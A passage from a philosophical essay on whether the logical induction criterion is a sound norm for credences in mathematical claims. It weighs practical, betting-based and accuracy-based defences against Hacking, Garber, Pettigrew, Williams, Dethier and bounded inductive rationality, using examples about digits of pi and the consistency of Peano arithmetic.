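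However, exploitability can be much harder to identify than incoherence. Anyone can check the woman's 20-cent loss in a minute. But a reasoner might price every sentence at 50 cents while some other computer program keeps running, and switch to a logical inductor's prices if that program ever stops. If the program stops, the reasoner has made mistakes on only finitely many days and meets the criterion. If it runs forever, the reasoner is exploitable. No procedure can confirm every case in which a program runs forever, so any procedure we use will fail to detect some exploitable reasoners of this kind. By contrast, a logically inconsistent set of beliefs always allows a finite proof of a contradiction.

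A fault that nobody can detect may still be a fault. But the fact that nobody can detect it weakens the comparison with inconsistency that Christensen relies on, and we then need another explanation of why failing to learn patterns is bad. One explanation is that the reasoner's credences are repeatedly inaccurate in a way it could have predicted, and money is only a convenient measure of that inaccuracy.

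### Judging credences by their fruits

Pettigrew, in *Dutch Books, Money Pumps, and 'By Their Fruits' Reasoning*, rejects the whole practice of condemning attitudes because of the choices they lead to. His example is Joachim, who is 60 per cent confident that Sarah is an astrophysicist and a climate activist, but only 30 per cent confident that she is an astrophysicist. Joachim will pay £50 for a £100 bet on the conjunction and will sell a £100 bet on "Sarah is an astrophysicist" for £40, so he is bound to lose at least £10. Pettigrew agrees that Joachim is irrational but denies that the bets prove it. He considers six accounts of the connection between credences and bets, and argues that none of them makes the argument work:

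| A credence of this kind ... | Pettigrew's objection |
|---|---|
| necessarily comes with the bet | A mental state can have everything else we expect of the credence without leading to the bet. |
| leads to the bet by a law of nature | There is no such law. |
| very probably leads to the bet | The agent may rarely make all the losing bets, and the fault may lie in how he responds to his credences. |
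| requires him to bet | He should correct his credences first and then choose. |
| permits him to bet | He should still correct his credences first. |
| gives him some reason to bet | Harmless beliefs can give us reasons for choices that together lose money. |

Pettigrew illustrates the problem with probable bets by imagining someone with 1,000 credences, each of which has a 99 per cent chance of leading to the relevant bet. If these chances are independent, the person will make all 1,000 bets only about once in 23,000 times. This objection has less force against exploitation, because a trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents every day does not need the reasoner to accept every order. If the reasoner refuses one day in a hundred, the trader's gains grow 1 per cent more slowly but still have no limit. Pettigrew's other point about probable bets does apply to exploitation. If falling in love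 made him eat nothing but mud and leaves for a week, we would blame his response and not his love. We could equally blame the way a reasoner acts on its credences and not the credences themselves.

He objects to views like Christensen's, which read the connection as a requirement. If the argument succeeds, Joachim's credences are irrational, and surely nobody ought to act on irrational credences. Joachim ought to repair them, and once he has, they will no longer support the losing bets, so the argument's success would make its own premise false.

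A defender of the logical induction criterion can partly avoid this. Joachim can see today which two credences conflict, whereas a reasoner with an exploitable method may have credences today that a good method would also have given it, such as 0.5 in a theorem that the deductive process has not yet reached. There may be nothing to repair today, and it may be right to act on those credences. But the same is true of every other day taken by itself, since the criterion sets no date by which the reasoner must have improved. The defender has to accept that a reasoner can act reasonably each day and still follow an unreasonable policy. This is consistent, but it makes exploitability an odd sort of practical fault.

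### A theory that starts with choices

Another possibility is to start with decisions rather than derive practical norms from credences. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, consider an agent that faces a sequence of decision problems. In each round it chooses one of finitely many options, announces an estimate of the reward it will get, and receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory does not specify what rewards the other options would have given, and it requires the agent only to do well in the present round, without considering effects on later ones.

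The agent gets advice from a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a computer can evaluate within a certain time. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

1. It does not overestimate. The average of its estimates minus its rewards must have a limit of zero or less, or at least must eventually stay below any positive number.
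2. It has good grounds for rejecting hypotheses. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must test it by following its recommendations in some rounds. In those tests the rewards must fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit, as measured in the rounds when the agent rejects the hypothesis.

An agent has to find good options to meet both conditions, but it could meet either one alone without doing so. It could avoid overestimating by always expecting a reward of 0, and it could avoid rejecting any hypothesis by always expecting a reward of 1.

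Suppose that in each round the agent can either take a sure amount or receive a remote binary digit of pi, which is 0 or 1. Suppose also that the digits are 1 half the time and that the agent can't predict them, and that the sure amount alternates between 0.3 and 0.8. One hypothesis always recommends the sure amount and promises exactly that. Since it always keeps its promise, the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimates must eventually be at least 0.3 and 0.8 in the respective rounds. Another hypothesis always recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It beats its promise by 0.01 on average, so the agent can't go on rejecting it either. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run the agent's estimates must therefore be at least about 0.5 when the sure amount is 0.3, and at least 0.8 when it is 0.8, for an average of 0.65. Only one of these policies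 earns that much:

| Policy | Reward when the sure amount is 0.3 | Reward when it is 0.8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure amount | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| Always take the digit | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average | 0.50 |
| Take the digit only when the sure amount is 0.3 | 0.5 on average | 0.8 | 0.65 |

An agent that followed either of the other policies would overestimate its rewards. It must therefore follow the best policy in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

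Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a computer can run such an agent, using an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and collects the reward. Hypotheses that promise too much run out of money, but small allowances let each of them eventually bid again. The total paid in allowances per round shrinks towards zero, so the agent's average overestimate does too. The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses, but only slightly more.

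They also prove that if the agent can efficiently identify an option with a guaranteed reward in each round, its average reward in the long run will be at least the average of those guarantees. They interpret this as protection against schemes for extracting money, since an agent that can walk away with a guaranteed sum will not, on average, end up with less. A similar theorem covers options whose rewards, like the digits of pi, are unpredictable but have a known average.

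This is a better practical theory than the argument from exploitation, because it is about rewards from the start and doesn't need to assume that anyone bets. But its guarantees also concern the long run, so an agent need not treat digits of pi sensibly at first. Oesterheld and colleagues say that no theory could determine how best to use ten hours of computing on any given problem, or at what odds to bet with our colleagues on Goldbach's conjecture. Their theory limits the computing time of hypotheses but does not reduce an agent's rewards to account for the thinking it does.

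The theory is also more tolerant of losses than the criterion. It only constrains averages, so an agent can satisfy it while throwing away a cent on days 1, 10, 100 and so on forever. The agent's total loss grows without limit, but its average loss per day shrinks to zero. Under the criterion, a trader who collected those cents would be exploiting the agent. This is one reason to doubt that practical considerations support the full ban on exploitation.

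The theory's agent need not have credences in sentences. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that using a logical inductor's credences to choose the option with the highest expected reward runs into trouble over options the agent does not take. In one of their examples, an agent can take a certain 0.5, or an option that pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the certain 0.5 in this same problem, and 0 otherwise. Whenever the agent takes the second option, it gets nothing. Their agent learns from this to take the 0.5 in nearly every round, and needs no credence about what the other option would have paid. They suspect that logical inductors could help to build such agents if the agents sometimes chose at random, but they don't want rationality to require random choices.

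The theory evaluates only choices and estimates of reward, so if Dora chooses and estimates as well as Anna does, she is not at fault under the theory, even if she also gives credence 0.9 to each of ten possible values of the same digit. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether some modification of the theory would imply the kinds of coherence that logical inductors have.

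## Is exploitability a fault in relation to truth?

Dora's ten credences of 0.9 need not affect any choice she makes, but nine of them are far from the truth. On the squared measure of inaccuracy used earlier, known as the Brier score, her total is 7.30 and Anna's is 0.90, whatever the digit is. So something is wrong with Dora's credences even if she never acts on them. An alethic defence of the logical induction criterion would extend this criticism to everyone with exploitable credences.

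### Profit as a measure of error

Let v be the truth value of a sentence, 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. A trader who buys a $1 share in the sentence at a price of p gains v − p dollars, which is also the amount by which a credence of p falls short of the truth. On the alethic reading, a trader's profit is a running total of the reasoner's errors, with dollars serving only as the unit of measurement.

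A short calculation connects this total to the Brier score. If we change a credence from p to q, its inaccuracy falls by

(v − p)² − (v − q)² = 2(q − p)(v − p) − (q − p)².

The first term on the right is the profit from buying 2(q − p) shares at the old price p, or from selling them if q is lower than p. The trader's profit is therefore the gain in accuracy plus (q − p)². Here are the figures for raising a credence from 0.5 to 0.8, which corresponds to buying 0.6 of a share at 50 cents:

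| | If the sentence is true | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy at 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Inaccuracy at 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Gain in accuracy | 0.21 | −0.39 |
| Trader's profit | $0.30 | −$0.30 |
| Profit minus gain in accuracy | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Suppose a rule revises a reasoner's credences every day, a program can write out each day's rule efficiently, and the revised credences vary continuously with the original ones. For each plausible world, we add up the accuracy that the revisions have gained so far. If these totals have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound, the trader who makes the matching purchases and sales exploits the reasoner, because its net worth in each world is always at least as high as the total. Therefore, no efficient, continuous rule can make a logical inductor's credences more accurate without limit at a limited risk.

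Such a rule exists for Boris's policy of giving credence 0.91 to a 9 for every remote digit of pi. If about one digit in ten is a 9, changing 0.91 to 0.1 reduces his inaccuracy by about 0.66 per digit on average. The matching trader sells him 1.62 tickets on each digit and makes an average of about $1.31 per digit. The rule has to limit how many unsettled digits it revises at once, just as the trader had to limit its unsettled bets. Otherwise the revised credences could be much less accurate in total than Boris's in some world that nobody has yet ruled out.

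### Profits without much accuracy

The converse needs a further condition, because the squared term can outweigh a small profit. Suppose a reasoner gives credence 0.5 to each sentence in a long list, and 51 per cent of them are true. A trader who buys one share in each makes an average of a cent per share. But buying a whole share corresponds to raising the credence from 0.5 to 1, which would increase the average inaccuracy from 0.25 to 0.49. The correction is in the right direction but far too large. Buying a fiftieth of a share in each sentence would correspond to raising the credence to 0.51, which would make the reasoner slightly more accurate.

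Smaller orders are not enough if the errors shrink quickly. Take the reasoner whose credences in "it will rain" and "it will not rain" add up to 1 + 2^−n on day n. Taking half the excess off each credence reduces their total inaccuracy by half the square of the excess, whatever the weather, and no other revision guarantees more. Over all the days, these reductions add up to only 1/6, less than the inaccuracy of a single credence of 0.5. Yet the trader can make a dollar every day by selling 2^n pairs of tickets on day n.

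We can restore the converse by counting some errors more heavily than others. If a sentence has weight w, we match a purchase of s shares with raising the credence by s/2w, and a sale with lowering it by the same amount, stopping at 1 or 0. The weighted gain in accuracy is then at least the trader's profit minus s²/4w. With large enough weights, we can make the total of the subtracted terms as small as we like, so every exploiting trader has a matching rule that improves the weighted score without limit. But in the rain example, the weights would have to grow about as fast as 4^n. It is hard to see why an error about the weather on day 100 should matter some 10^60 times as much as an error today. Ordinary accuracy therefore supports a ban on many exploitable patterns, but not on all of them.

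Work on forecasting uses the same connection between bets and accuracy. In *Defensive forecasting for optimal prediction with expert advice* (2007), a learner announces a probability for each event, and each expert's forecast may depend on that probability through a continuous function. Each expert is therefore a rule for revising the learner's forecast. The learner can still ensure that its total Brier score never exceeds the best expert's by more than half the natural logarithm of the number of experts. With a thousand experts, that is about 3.5, however many rounds they play. The learner does this by choosing a forecast at which the experts, taken together, cannot gain on it whether or not the event happens. Such a forecast exists because the functions are continuous, and Garrabrant and colleagues use continuity in the same way to find prices at which a trader will neither buy nor sell.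 *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) traces this method to Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, and uses it to derive algorithms for several other tasks, including calibration, which requires that events given a 30 per cent forecast happen about 30 per cent of the time.

*Leading strategies in competitive on-line prediction* gives a stronger result by constructing strategies that outperform every rival in a certain class by the divergence between the two sets of predictions, so that "the only way to compete with the leading strategy is to imitate it". The squared term in our formula has the same effect. If a trader only breaks even against a reasoner, the revised credences that the trader's orders represent are less accurate than the reasoner's by the sum of the squared differences between them.

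In these forecasting games, someone announces the outcome at the end of each round, so the scores measure real errors. A logical inductor may wait billions of days for a proof, or never get one. Until then, we can only say how accurate a credence would be in each plausible world, and whether that bears on truth depends on why those worlds count.

### Accuracy for people who have not done the logic

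In *Accuracy, Logic and Degree of Belief*, Williams asks whether the value of true belief can explain what is wrong with inconsistency, and considers Joyce's accuracy argument a plausible way to explain it. The argument has to change to apply to someone who hasn't worked out every logical consequence, and Pettigrew and Williams have both adapted it.

Pettigrew asks which worlds count when we call a choice irrational because another option is better in all of them. If only the actual world counted, every choice that turned out badly would be irrational. If only the metaphysically possible worlds counted, people would be irrational for not knowing, for example, that two names belong to the same man. He concludes that the worlds that count are the personally possible ones, meaning those that a person's experience, reasoning and other mental activity haven't ruled out. Unlike Hacking, he does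 not define them by what the person knows, so he avoids Garber's complaint about relying on knowledge.

His norm, Personal Probabilism, requires a person's credences to be a weighted average of the truth values of sentences in her personally possible worlds. The theorem behind the accuracy argument also holds for these worlds. On the Brier score, among other measures, her credences violate the norm if and only if some other credences are more accurate than hers in all of those worlds.

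Suppose the woman at the races has credence 0.5 in "Ash wins", 0.4 in "Birch wins" and 0.7 in a third sentence, which means that Ash or Birch wins. If she hasn't noticed how the third sentence relates to the others, all eight combinations of true and false are possible for her, and any credences are acceptable. When she notices what it means, four combinations remain. Her credence in it must then be at least as high as each of the others and no higher than their sum, so 0.7 is still acceptable. When she also learns that the horses cannot both win, her credence in the third sentence must equal the sum of the other two, 0.9. If she keeps her old credences, they will be less accurate than 0.43, 0.33 and 0.76, whichever horse wins.

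Pettigrew argues similarly about how to revise credences after learning some logic. Suppose a student has credence 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B", and is drawing up a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. She has never considered the sentence "A and B", so she has no credence in it to condition on. But her three credences imply how her confidence is divided among four worlds, with 2/12 for both, 1/12 for A alone, 6/12 for B alone and 3/12 for neither. If the table rules out "both", she should rescale the other three shares, which gives her credences of 1/10 in A, 3/5 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". For any plan that doesn't fit this pattern, some other pair of earlier and later credences has a lower total inaccuracy in every world.

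He also proves an accuracy version of Good's principle. A person never expects free information to make her less accurate on average. If the information costs money, she needs an exchange rate between accuracy and money, but we can then criticise her for skipping a calculation that was worth its price. This version has the same weakness as Good's. Anna expects a calculation to improve her accuracy over the ten possible values of a digit by 0.90, while Boris, with his unfounded opinion, expects it to improve his by only 0.17.

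Pettigrew considers the objection that logical omniscience might return in another form. A sentence could be true in every world a person hasn't ruled out without her realising it, and she would still have to be certain of it. He replies that she must have ruled out the worlds where it is false, which "cannot happen without you realising it". This seems right if she did so in one step, but more doubtful if she took several. Kelly, for example, has ruled out the worlds in which she isn't near a grizzly cub and those in which someone is near a cub and safe. She is in danger in every world that remains, but she hasn't put the two together. A long proof could leave a mathematician in the same position, with only the last inference missing. Pettigrew could say that a person rules out the worlds where the sentence is false only when she combines her results. He would then need to explain what it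 takes to combine them, but he leaves questions about how people rule out worlds to others.

In *Rational Illogicality*, Williams starts from uncertainty about logic itself. The sentence "This sentence is not true" creates a paradox. Some philosophers respond by denying the principle that either a sentence or its negation must hold, and others keep the principle and give up something else. A person who has heard both sides may be only 50 per cent confident of the principle. Each side would say that the right credence is 0 or 1, but it would be strange to call her irrational.

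Williams begins with an external norm, that we ought to have the more accurate of two sets of credences. Everybody constantly breaks this norm because nobody knows all the facts. To turn it into guidance, he restates it from the person's own point of view. She should have one set of credences rather than another when the first is more accurate in every world she regards as possible. He calls this norm doxastic probabilism, and it has the same mathematical form as Pettigrew's.

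Williams's norm constrains even someone who is unsure which logic is correct. Sally has read an apparent counterexample to modus ponens and is only 80 per cent confident that the rule is valid. She is certain of A and of "if A then C", but her credence in C is 0.5. Under Williams's norm it should be at least 0.8, because she gives 80 per cent of her confidence to worlds where modus ponens holds, and C is true in all of them. A norm that applied only to rules she recognised as valid would not rule out her credence of 0.5.

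Dogramaci objects that a norm of this kind is empty because nobody will ever break it. Suppose someone gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.5, snow 0.5, and rain or snow 0.75. If rain and snow exclude each other, he seems to have broken the rule for adding probabilities, but we can always say instead that he thinks a day with both is possible. Dogramaci thinks this description will always be the better one. Pettigrew replies that even if there is no sentence of which everyone must be certain, each person may still have to be certain of some. Pettigrew himself has proved a certain tautology many times and has ruled out the worlds where it is false, so he would violate his own norm if some lapse left him with a credence of 0.5 in it. This is a good reply, provided we can find out, without looking at someone's credences, which worlds they have ruled out.

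Logical induction avoids this difficulty because the deductive process determines which worlds are plausible, whatever the reasoner thinks. But this raises the problem Dethier discusses in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*. A defender of the ordinary accuracy argument might exclude worlds that violate logic on the grounds that they could not be actual. Dethier argues that the same reasoning would exclude worlds where some whales are not mammals, since many philosophers hold that whales are necessarily mammals. Everyone would then have to be certain that whales are mammals, even people with no evidence about whales. The truths of logic are distinguished by how we can come to know them, which is a matter of evidence rather than truth.

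Dethier adds that if we include impossible worlds, "accuracy" measures closeness to what we haven't yet ruled out rather than closeness to the truth, because impossible worlds are not candidates for the truth. We then need a new explanation of why accuracy matters. Williams and Pettigrew can say that it measures how well people are doing by their own lights. The worlds in logical induction depend on a list of proofs, so a defender of the criterion would have to explain why a reasoner should care about doing well relative to that list.

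### Where proof and truth come apart

The sentences on the list need not even be true. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers, and nearly all mathematicians believe it is consistent. Kurt Gödel proved that if these axioms are consistent, their consistency cannot be proved from them. So we can add the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" without producing a contradiction. A deductive process can list the theorems of this enlarged theory, and Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm will produce a logical inductor for that process.

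This inductor becomes certain that a contradiction can be derived from Peano arithmetic. It also learns, by about day n, that no such derivation has fewer than 10^n symbols, because each such claim is a theorem. These credences are logically consistent, so the inductor can be coherent in the limit while being completely wrong about the added axiom.

Changing the reasoner's credence in that axiom from 1 to 0.5 would reduce its actual inaccuracy by 0.75 every day. The matching trader sells one share a day for almost $1. But the axiom is true in every plausible world, so the trader owes $1 on each share and never makes a profit. A very simple and efficient rule would therefore reduce the total inaccuracy of the credences by an amount that grows without limit, even though no trader can exploit them.

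A logical inductor for Peano arithmetic never becomes certain whether Peano arithmetic is consistent. Its credence settles at some value between 0 and 1. If that value is 0.8 and the axioms are consistent, its squared error on this sentence approaches 0.04 a day and does not fall to 0.

A reasoner does better here if it believes every universal claim whose instances can be checked until somebody finds a counterexample. The consistency claim is of this kind, since it means that no proof ends in a contradiction, and we can check any particular proof. The reasoner ends up with the truth about each such claim, because a search will eventually find a counterexample if the claim is false, and the reasoner was right from the start if it is true. But a trader who followed this policy would buy shares in the consistency of Peano arithmetic every day, and its losses would have no limit in the plausible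 worlds where Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. So the trader doesn't exploit the inductor, even though its policy is more accurate than the inductor.

Garrabrant and colleagues discuss a related requirement, due to the logician Haim Gaifman, that a reasoner should approach certainty about a true universal claim as it sees more and more instances. They explain that no computable method can meet this requirement and also become coherent about all sentences in the limit. A defender of logical induction can therefore say that coherence requires the inductor's doubts. This fairly answers the charge that the inductor overlooks something easy. But a person who cared only about truth might prefer to be right about every universal claim and accept some incoherence elsewhere.

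Exploitable credences can also be more accurate than the proposed improvement. The coin-toss reasoner's credence that the first k tosses are all true is 2^−k. Suppose that on day k we raise this credence by 1/(2k). In the worst case, these changes add about 1.1 to the reasoner's total inaccuracy, and if every toss is true, they reduce it without limit, so the matching trader exploits the reasoner. But if the first toss is false, every change moves a credence further from the truth, and the original credences are always more accurate than the raised ones.

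### How much an appeal to truth can support

One reply is to restrict the criterion to sound theories, those whose axioms are all true. This excludes the theory with the false axiom. It also ensures that the world in which every sentence has its actual truth value always remains plausible, so a trader who profits in every plausible world profits in fact, and the reasoner's errors are real. The restriction is reasonable, but it is a condition on the reasoner's source of information. No general procedure can determine whether a set of axioms is sound, and a reasoner with bad axioms might be using them as well as anyone could. We might compare such a reasoner to a juror who, through no fault of her own, reaches the wrong verdict because all the witnesses deceived her.

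The comparison with the juror makes the criterion more plausible as a norm, but anyone who makes it concedes Dethier's point. We excuse her because she responded well to her evidence, though she ended up far from the truth. Soundness does not help with undecided sentences either. Gödel also proved that a sound theory whose axioms a computer can list will leave some truths of arithmetic unproved, so an inductor for a sound theory will still give some true sentences a limiting probability below 1.

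Williams's norm offers a way to connect the evidence with the truth. If a rule of revision gains accuracy without limit in every plausible world, then from the reasoner's point of view it must do better in the long run, so a reasoner who cares about truth has reason to adopt it. This argument has to extend Williams's norm from one day's credences to a policy, which seems a natural step. But the argument supports only the weaker ban on unlimited gains in *every* plausible world, which the coin-toss reasoner satisfies.

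The rest of the criterion requires a reasoner to stay open to simple patterns that may not be there. Someone who values accuracy could have a reason for this too, since the coin-toss reasoner could avoid unlimited inaccuracy in one world by accepting at most 1.1 units of added inaccuracy in the others. But in the limit the reasoner gives that world no chance of being actual, and by its own expectations the protection isn't worth the added inaccuracy. To persuade it, we would have to argue that it should care about the worst case, or that it should have given simple worlds a higher probability from the start. Either claim may be right, but neither follows from valuing accuracy.

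These difficulties matter much less for calculations. A consistent theory that includes ordinary arithmetic cannot prove a false result about a digit of pi, because it also proves the correct one. Even the inductor that is certain that Peano arithmetic is inconsistent will therefore end up with the right value for every digit. When a trader profits from Boris's policy of expecting 9s, Boris's credences are further from the truth, on average, than they would be if he changed them all to 0.1. Like the criterion itself, this complaint applies to his method and not to his credence about any single digit.

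## Mathematical credences on which no choice depends

Most mathematical claims a person could have an opinion about, such as claims about remote digits of pi, will never affect what she does. Her credence in such a claim is unused if she would make the same choices throughout her life whatever the credence was. Nobody can defend the logical induction criterion for unused credences by pointing to practical harm, because these credences do none, so if getting them wrong is a fault, it must be one for some other reason.

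### Claims that nobody settles, uses or considers

A claim can be of no practical use even though people have thought about it and settled it. Computers calculated the 87,653rd digit of pi decades ago, and hardly anyone's choices depend on it. People also act on some claims that they cannot settle. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so a deductive process that lists its theorems never settles the matter. Yet a logician deciding whether to spend a year looking for a contradiction has to act on her credence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.

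Other claims never occur to anyone. There are about 10^101 claims that give a value for one of the first 10^100 digits of pi, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe, so nobody could consider more than a tiny fraction of these claims. An unconsidered claim can still have consequences. For example, two of an engineer's programs might run out of memory at the same moment, though she never asked whether they could. She had no credence about this, so if she made a mistake, it was failing to ask.

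Garber describes a degree of belief as a measure of confidence that is "manifested in the choices" a person makes among bets and actions. It is more sensible to include the choices she would make if she had the chance than to count only those she actually makes. If only actual choices counted, a credence that affected none of them would be impossible. Boris would pay 91 cents for a ticket that Anna thinks is worth 10 cents, and this is a real difference between them even if nobody ever sells such tickets.

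### A remote digit of pi

Suppose nobody will ever compute the 10^100th digit, and Anna, Boris and Dora never act on their credences about it. Hacking's axioms still apply to these credences. If Dora knows that a digit has only one value, her ten credences of 0.9 break the axioms, while Anna's and Boris's do not. But Hacking's bets no longer support this verdict, because his contract pays only when people find out the answer. If everyone knows that nobody will find out, an opponent who sells Anna a single ticket for 10 cents is sure to keep the money. She is as certain to lose as Dora is, though nothing is wrong with her credences.

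On Garber's local approach, a person can treat "the digit is a 0", "the digit is a 1" and so on as ten atomic sentences. This gives 1,024 possible worlds, including one in which all ten sentences are true, so even Dora is coherent. She could exclude that world by becoming certain that exactly one of the ten is true, and her credences would then have to add up to 1. But coherence doesn't require her to be certain that exactly one is true, because this is not a tautology of her language. Boris is coherent whether or not he is certain of it.

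The logical induction criterion applies to the digit only as part of a sequence. Consider the digits in positions 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, of which the 10^100th digit is the hundredth. For each of these digits, a program can easily write out the claim that it is a 9, even though computing the digit is hard. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the digits are unpredictable, a logical inductor's credence in the nth claim on day n must approach 0.1. "Unpredictable" here means that about one digit in ten is a 9, both in the whole list and among the digits that any efficient rule picks out, even if the rule uses the inductor's own prices.

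A trader can therefore exploit Boris's policy of expecting 9s on this list too, but doing so may take a very long time. Suppose the deductive process proves the digit in position 10^n on day 10^n, and the trader limits its risk by waiting for each answer before selling Boris another ticket. On day 1 it sells a ticket for the digit in position 10, which it can settle on day 10. That day it sells a ticket for the digit in position 10^10, which it can't settle for about 27 million years. The next ticket is for the digit in position 10^(10^10). The trader could go faster by keeping several tickets open at once, but someone worried about losing money would still have no reason to worry about this trader.

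### Two sentences that nobody can prove

The digit is at least provable in principle. Garrabrant and colleagues also consider two sentences that their axioms can never prove, although the axioms do prove that at least one of them is true. This is the example in which a trader bought tickets at 20 and 30 cents. We can construct a pair of this kind as follows:

- A: the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and Peano arithmetic is consistent.
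- B: the 87,653rd digit of pi is odd, and Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

Suppose the digit is odd. "A or B" is true exactly when the digit is odd, so a calculation will eventually prove it. But a proof of A would also prove that Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove if it is consistent. If its axioms are true, Peano arithmetic cannot prove B either.

Since A and B cannot both be true, there are three possibilities for a trader who has paid $5 for ten tickets on A at 20 cents each and ten on B at 30 cents each:

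| World | Value of the tickets | Trader's net worth | Plausible before the digit is proved? | Plausible afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is true | $10 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| B is true | $10 | $5 | Yes | Yes |
| Neither is true | $0 | −$5 | Yes | No |

Nobody ever pays the trader, and its position improves only because the world in which it loses stops being plausible. This counts as a gain because the definition of exploitation values a ticket at $1 in every plausible world where the sentence is true, whether or not anyone ever finds out that it is. If the reasoner keeps the same prices after the proof, the trader can exploit the reasoner by buying ten more of each ticket every day, which adds $5 a day to the trader's net worth in every plausible world.

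The reasoner's credences in A and B must therefore approach a total of 1. If a program can efficiently write out a long list of similar pairs, the reasoner's credences in the nth pair must total nearly 1 by day n, even if proving "A or B" for that pair takes far longer. The criterion does not determine how to divide the total between the two sentences. In the limit, the credences may be 0.4 and 0.6, or 0.99 and 0.01, but neither may be 0.

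Hacking's axioms lead to a similar requirement by a different route. A person who knows that the digit is odd, and has worked out what this means for A and B, must have credences in them that add up to 1. But under Hacking's contract, an opponent who buys her tickets for $5 will never collect, so the opponent loses money and she profits from her incoherence. If both of them know that nobody will ever find out which sentence is true, a ticket on either is worth nothing. Changing the contract to pay whenever a sentence is true would not help, since nobody would ever know which tickets to pay.

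The example is therefore decisive for how we should understand the criterion. The criterion forbids a lasting pair of prices here, even though no money would change hands after the sale and the reasoner would keep the trader's $5. So the problem with those prices isn't that they leave the reasoner poorer. A reader who has seen only the example of the trader who buys "1 + 1 = 2" for 50 cents could miss this and think that the criterion protects reasoners from handing over money.

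Like the criterion, Garber's definition of coherence evaluates bets in possible worlds, regardless of who collects. If a person has entered A and B in her local language, knows that they exclude each other, and learns "A or B", conditionalization changes her credences from 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.4 and 0.6. So keeping the old credences can also be incoherent on his theory, but only if she has entered both sentences. Garber expects people to enter just those sentences that "pertain to the problem at hand", and A and B will seldom pertain to any problem. If she enters "the digit is odd" as another atomic sentence, she can be certain of it and still keep her credences of 0.2 and 0.3, because her language no longer represents the part that the three sentences share.

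### A credence held for one day

Clara reads about a conjecture. For an hour or two she has credence 0.7 that it is true and 0.6 that it is false, and then she forgets about it. Hacking's axioms forbid these credences if she has noticed that exactly one of the two claims must be true. Garber forbids them whether or not she has noticed this, because he treats coherence as a requirement on a person's credences at each moment.

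The logical induction criterion doesn't forbid them, because bad prices on finitely many days can't violate it. A trader could have made $300 that afternoon by selling Clara a thousand pairs of tickets, but one day's profit doesn't amount to exploitation under the criterion.

A person can hold an opinion for decades without examining it. In the theory of logical induction, though, the reasoner has a price for every sentence on every day, so an unchanged opinion counts as a new offer each day. If Clara stops thinking about hers and her credences stay at 0.7 and 0.6, a trader can sell her a pair of tickets for $1.30 every day, owe her $1 on each pair, and exploit her. The criterion therefore allows her to have such credences as long as she doesn't neglect them permanently.

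A habit of brief credences can also violate the logical induction criterion. Suppose that Clara reads about a new conjecture every afternoon, has credence 0.7 in it and 0.6 in its negation, and forgets it by evening. Each day the trader sells her a ticket that pays $1 if the conjecture is true and another that pays $1 if it is false, for $1.30 in total. Only one ticket can pay out, so the trader makes 30 cents on each pair. This profit doesn't depend on Clara remembering the conjectures, because the trader never has to buy the tickets back.

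### A sentence that is not on the list

The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct keeps a finite list of sentences and their prices. They compare the list to a spreadsheet column, with the reasoner filling in a new column each day that is longer or more accurate than the last. They want an explicit list to separate what a reasoner already knows from what she could work out. Most people know that 1 + 1 is even, for example, but have to count if the sum has fifteen ones. Each day's list covers only sentences that appear in the traders' orders for that day.

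If a sentence and its negation are both missing from the list, the algorithm assigns 0 to each. These zeros are more naturally read as placeholders, needed because the theory requires a price for every sentence, even when the reasoner has no opinion yet. Taken literally, they would be terrible credences, since the reasoner would be certain that both sentences are false. Another placeholder, such as 1/2, would probably work as well.

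Hacking and Garber don't need to fill in credences that a person lacks. Hacking's axioms concern her betting rates, so they don't apply to a sentence for which she has no rate. Garber defines her credences over "at least some" of the sentences of her language. Once she has a credence in a sentence, that credence and her credence in its negation must immediately add up to 1.

The criterion lets an inductor leave a sentence off its list for a while, but if the axioms do not refute the sentence, the inductor must keep it on the list from some day on. This is because its credence in any such sentence must converge to a value above zero. There is no limit on how late that day may be. For any sentence, the inductor must therefore eventually list either the sentence or its negation, and both if the axioms leave the question open.

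Here are the results for all four cases:

| Credences | Hacking's theory | Local Bayesianism | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 in a 9 for a remote digit of pi | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed for one digit, but not as a policy for unpredictable digits |
| 0.2 and 0.3 in two unprovable sentences after a proof that one of them is true | The axioms forbid them once she has put together what she knows, but the bets give her no reason to obey | Forbidden if she has entered both sentences and learned "A or B" | Forbidden if they last |
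| 0.7 and 0.6 in a conjecture and its negation, for one day | Forbidden if she has noticed that they exclude each other | Forbidden | Allowed |
| 0 in an unlisted sentence and 0 in its negation | Does not apply | Does not apply until she enters the sentence | Allowed at first, but not forever |

No theory in the table is the strictest in every case. Hacking and Garber can criticise a person for what she thinks now, but only if the conflict is among sentences she has noticed or entered. The criterion applies to every sentence, including those she would never have thought to enter, but only in the long run.

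### Whether an unused credence may turn out to be useful

A natural reason to care about credences on which no choice depends is that we don't know in advance which ones they are. In 1940 the mathematician G. H. Hardy wrote that nobody had yet found a military use for number theory. Since the 1970s, widely used ciphers have relied on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Someone who had neglected her credences about factoring because she expected them never to matter would have been wrong.

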